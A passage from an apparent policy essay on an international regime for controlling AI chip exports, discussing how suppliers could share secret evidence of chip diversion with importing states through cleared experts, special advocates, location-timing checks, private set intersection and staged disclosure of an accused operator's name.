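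Classification levels let a member read some documents but not others. If a supplier could set the level alone, as states do at the OPCW, it could use a high level to hide a poorly supported file as well as to protect one that would be dangerous to disclose. A reviewer with the power to lower the level would limit this misuse.

An importing state could choose an expert with security clearance to read all the evidence in place of its diplomats. The expert could tell the minister whether the evidence was convincing, but not why. If the supplier did the vetting, it could turn away experts it expected to be difficult. Small states may have nobody qualified to judge an intercepted message, and would then have to share an expert with neighbours that compete with them for data centres.

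#### Removing the source

A summary with the source removed protects whoever collected the information. During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who went back to mass graves to destroy the evidence. But Carnegie and Carson point out that removing sensitive details also makes an accusation less credible, because governments have reasons to lie.

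Governments can also be mistaken. In December 2002 the United States accused Iraq of trying to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA asked for the evidence, received the documents in February 2003 and reported a month later that they were forgeries. A board that had voted on the accusation alone could not have discovered the forgery.

Special advocates are lawyers with security clearance who argue for an accused person in hearings the accused cannot attend. Britain has used them since the late 1990s, mainly in national security cases. The advocate can talk freely to the client before seeing the secret evidence, but afterwards only with permission. A Malaysian advocate might read that a warehouse held smuggled chips, but be unable to ask Malaysian customs whether it had been empty all year. Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that people under restrictions must learn enough of the allegations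 to instruct their advocates, even if this reveals something secret. A chip panel should follow the same rule for listed countries, which lose less than a suspected smuggler would gain from disclosure.

Voting on general criteria avoids most of these problems, because members need only statistics to decide how many missing chips should justify a listing. But members then have no say in how a supplier applies the criteria, and only the review panel could check whether it does so honestly.

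#### Checks that answer yes or no

Some technical checks could confirm a fact without revealing anything else. For example, servers at known places can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal's round trip from a server in Singapore to a chip takes at most 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. For a chip in southern China, some 2,000 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 20 milliseconds. Scher and Thiergart note that this check might disclose only a general location, but warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its answers.

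A yes would not rule out smuggling, because a chip in a smuggler's warehouse in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore, would pass. Whoever writes the question decides what counts as an acceptable answer, so importing states would need a vote on the questions.

Importing states would also need engineers on the design team. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses the fear that the country designing such a device might build in a hidden way to access it. The paper suggests designing the device jointly, or using two security processors from rival blocs that must agree on every output. Neither option is close to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties, such as built-in meters of chip use, are the least developed. It cites an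 estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for wide deployment.

Cryptography could help sooner with refusal notices. A method called private set intersection could let Thai customs check whether any buyer on its own list was also on the supplier's secret list, without either side seeing the other's remaining names. The method fails if members can submit as many names as they like. If Thailand had 60 data-centre operators, an official who wanted to warn the suspect could identify it by submitting all 60. The system would have to limit queries and record who made them.

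### Why each side might refuse

Intelligence services could respond to any sharing rule by sharing nothing, and they have withheld evidence before. The United States helped to fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but at first refused to give it evidence against top leaders. It relented after the tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential material, and the evidence helped prosecutors to indict Slobodan Milošević in 1999. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that stronger protection at the IAEA led states to share more and was followed by fewer undeclared nuclear sites. The data can include only disclosures that later became public, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) considers such sharing risky but essential, because intelligence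 agencies are better at finding the first clues and international inspectors have the standing to inspect sites.

These examples are only partly reassuring for a chip regime. The United States needed the tribunal to try Milošević, but it can stop chip shipments alone. It may also hold information from an ally that has not agreed to let it be shared further. The regime could let a supplier keep its evidence secret if the suspension bound only that supplier's own exporters. A supplier that wanted other countries to stop selling too would have to show the committee its evidence.

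Importing states may object that voting on a summary gives them no real say, and a simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose, as before, that a supplier's evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases, and that every summary sounds convincing. Members would confirm every suspension, and 20 per cent of them would be mistakes. Now suppose experts read the full files, catch 70 per cent of the unsound cases and wrongly reject 10 per cent of the sound ones. Of every 100 cases, the committee would confirm 72 sound and 6 unsound ones, so the share of mistakes among confirmed suspensions would fall to about 8 per cent. The committee would also wrongly lift eight sound suspensions.

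Even with full access to the files, importing states would not learn about the cases a supplier chose not to bring. Carnegie and Carson warn that governments can share or withhold intelligence to steer attention towards their rivals and away from their friends. The United States might, for example, bring six cases involving Malaysia and none involving an ally with the same problem. Random counts of chips in every member's data centres, including the suppliers', would give the regime some information that no intelligence service had selected.

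### Who learns the operator's name

Suppose American intelligence learns on a Monday that a data-centre operator in Johor is passing chips to a barred user. Under the emergency procedure, the operator's name could spread as follows.

| When | Who learns the name | What else they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before deliveries stop | The exporter's compliance officer | Only that shipments must stop |
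| Monday, once deliveries stop | The other seven suppliers and one designated Malaysian official | That the supplier suspects diversion, and how many chips should be on site |
| Within 24 hours | Inspectors and the customs officers at the gate | What to count and which vehicles to search |
| Within seven days | The four importing states on the committee | A summary for each government, and the full file for one cleared expert from each |
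| Within thirty days | The review panel | Everything |
| At the yearly review | The full board | Names in confirmed cases, and code numbers in rejected ones |

Only the supplier's government knows the accused company's name until deliveries stop. Nine governments have it by the end of that day, and 13 after a week. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, as assumed earlier, the risk of a leak rises from 1 per cent to 9 and then 12 per cent. But by then a leak is less useful as a warning because officers are already searching vehicles. The code numbers protect wrongly accused companies, which might lose customers who saw their names.

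Before deliveries stop, Malaysia's official could learn that inspectors will count chips in Johor the next day and that customs officers should be ready. The official can arrange this without the name or the evidence. Inspectors could also count chips at four data centres when they suspect only one, so that officers on the ground could not tell which one it was. The extra counts would cost money and inconvenience the three other operators, but they would protect an informant if inspectors searched whole buildings instead of going straight to the right room.

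The hardest case is when the supplier also suspects the official, perhaps because the official's relative owns the data centre. The supplier could then be allowed to stop deliveries and wait up to 48 hours before telling the host. Nobody would be watching the gate during that time, so the chips already inside might disappear. The supplier would have to record its reason for the review panel to read. Otherwise a supplier could use the exception every time, and Malaysia would learn of inspections on its own territory only after they had been decided.
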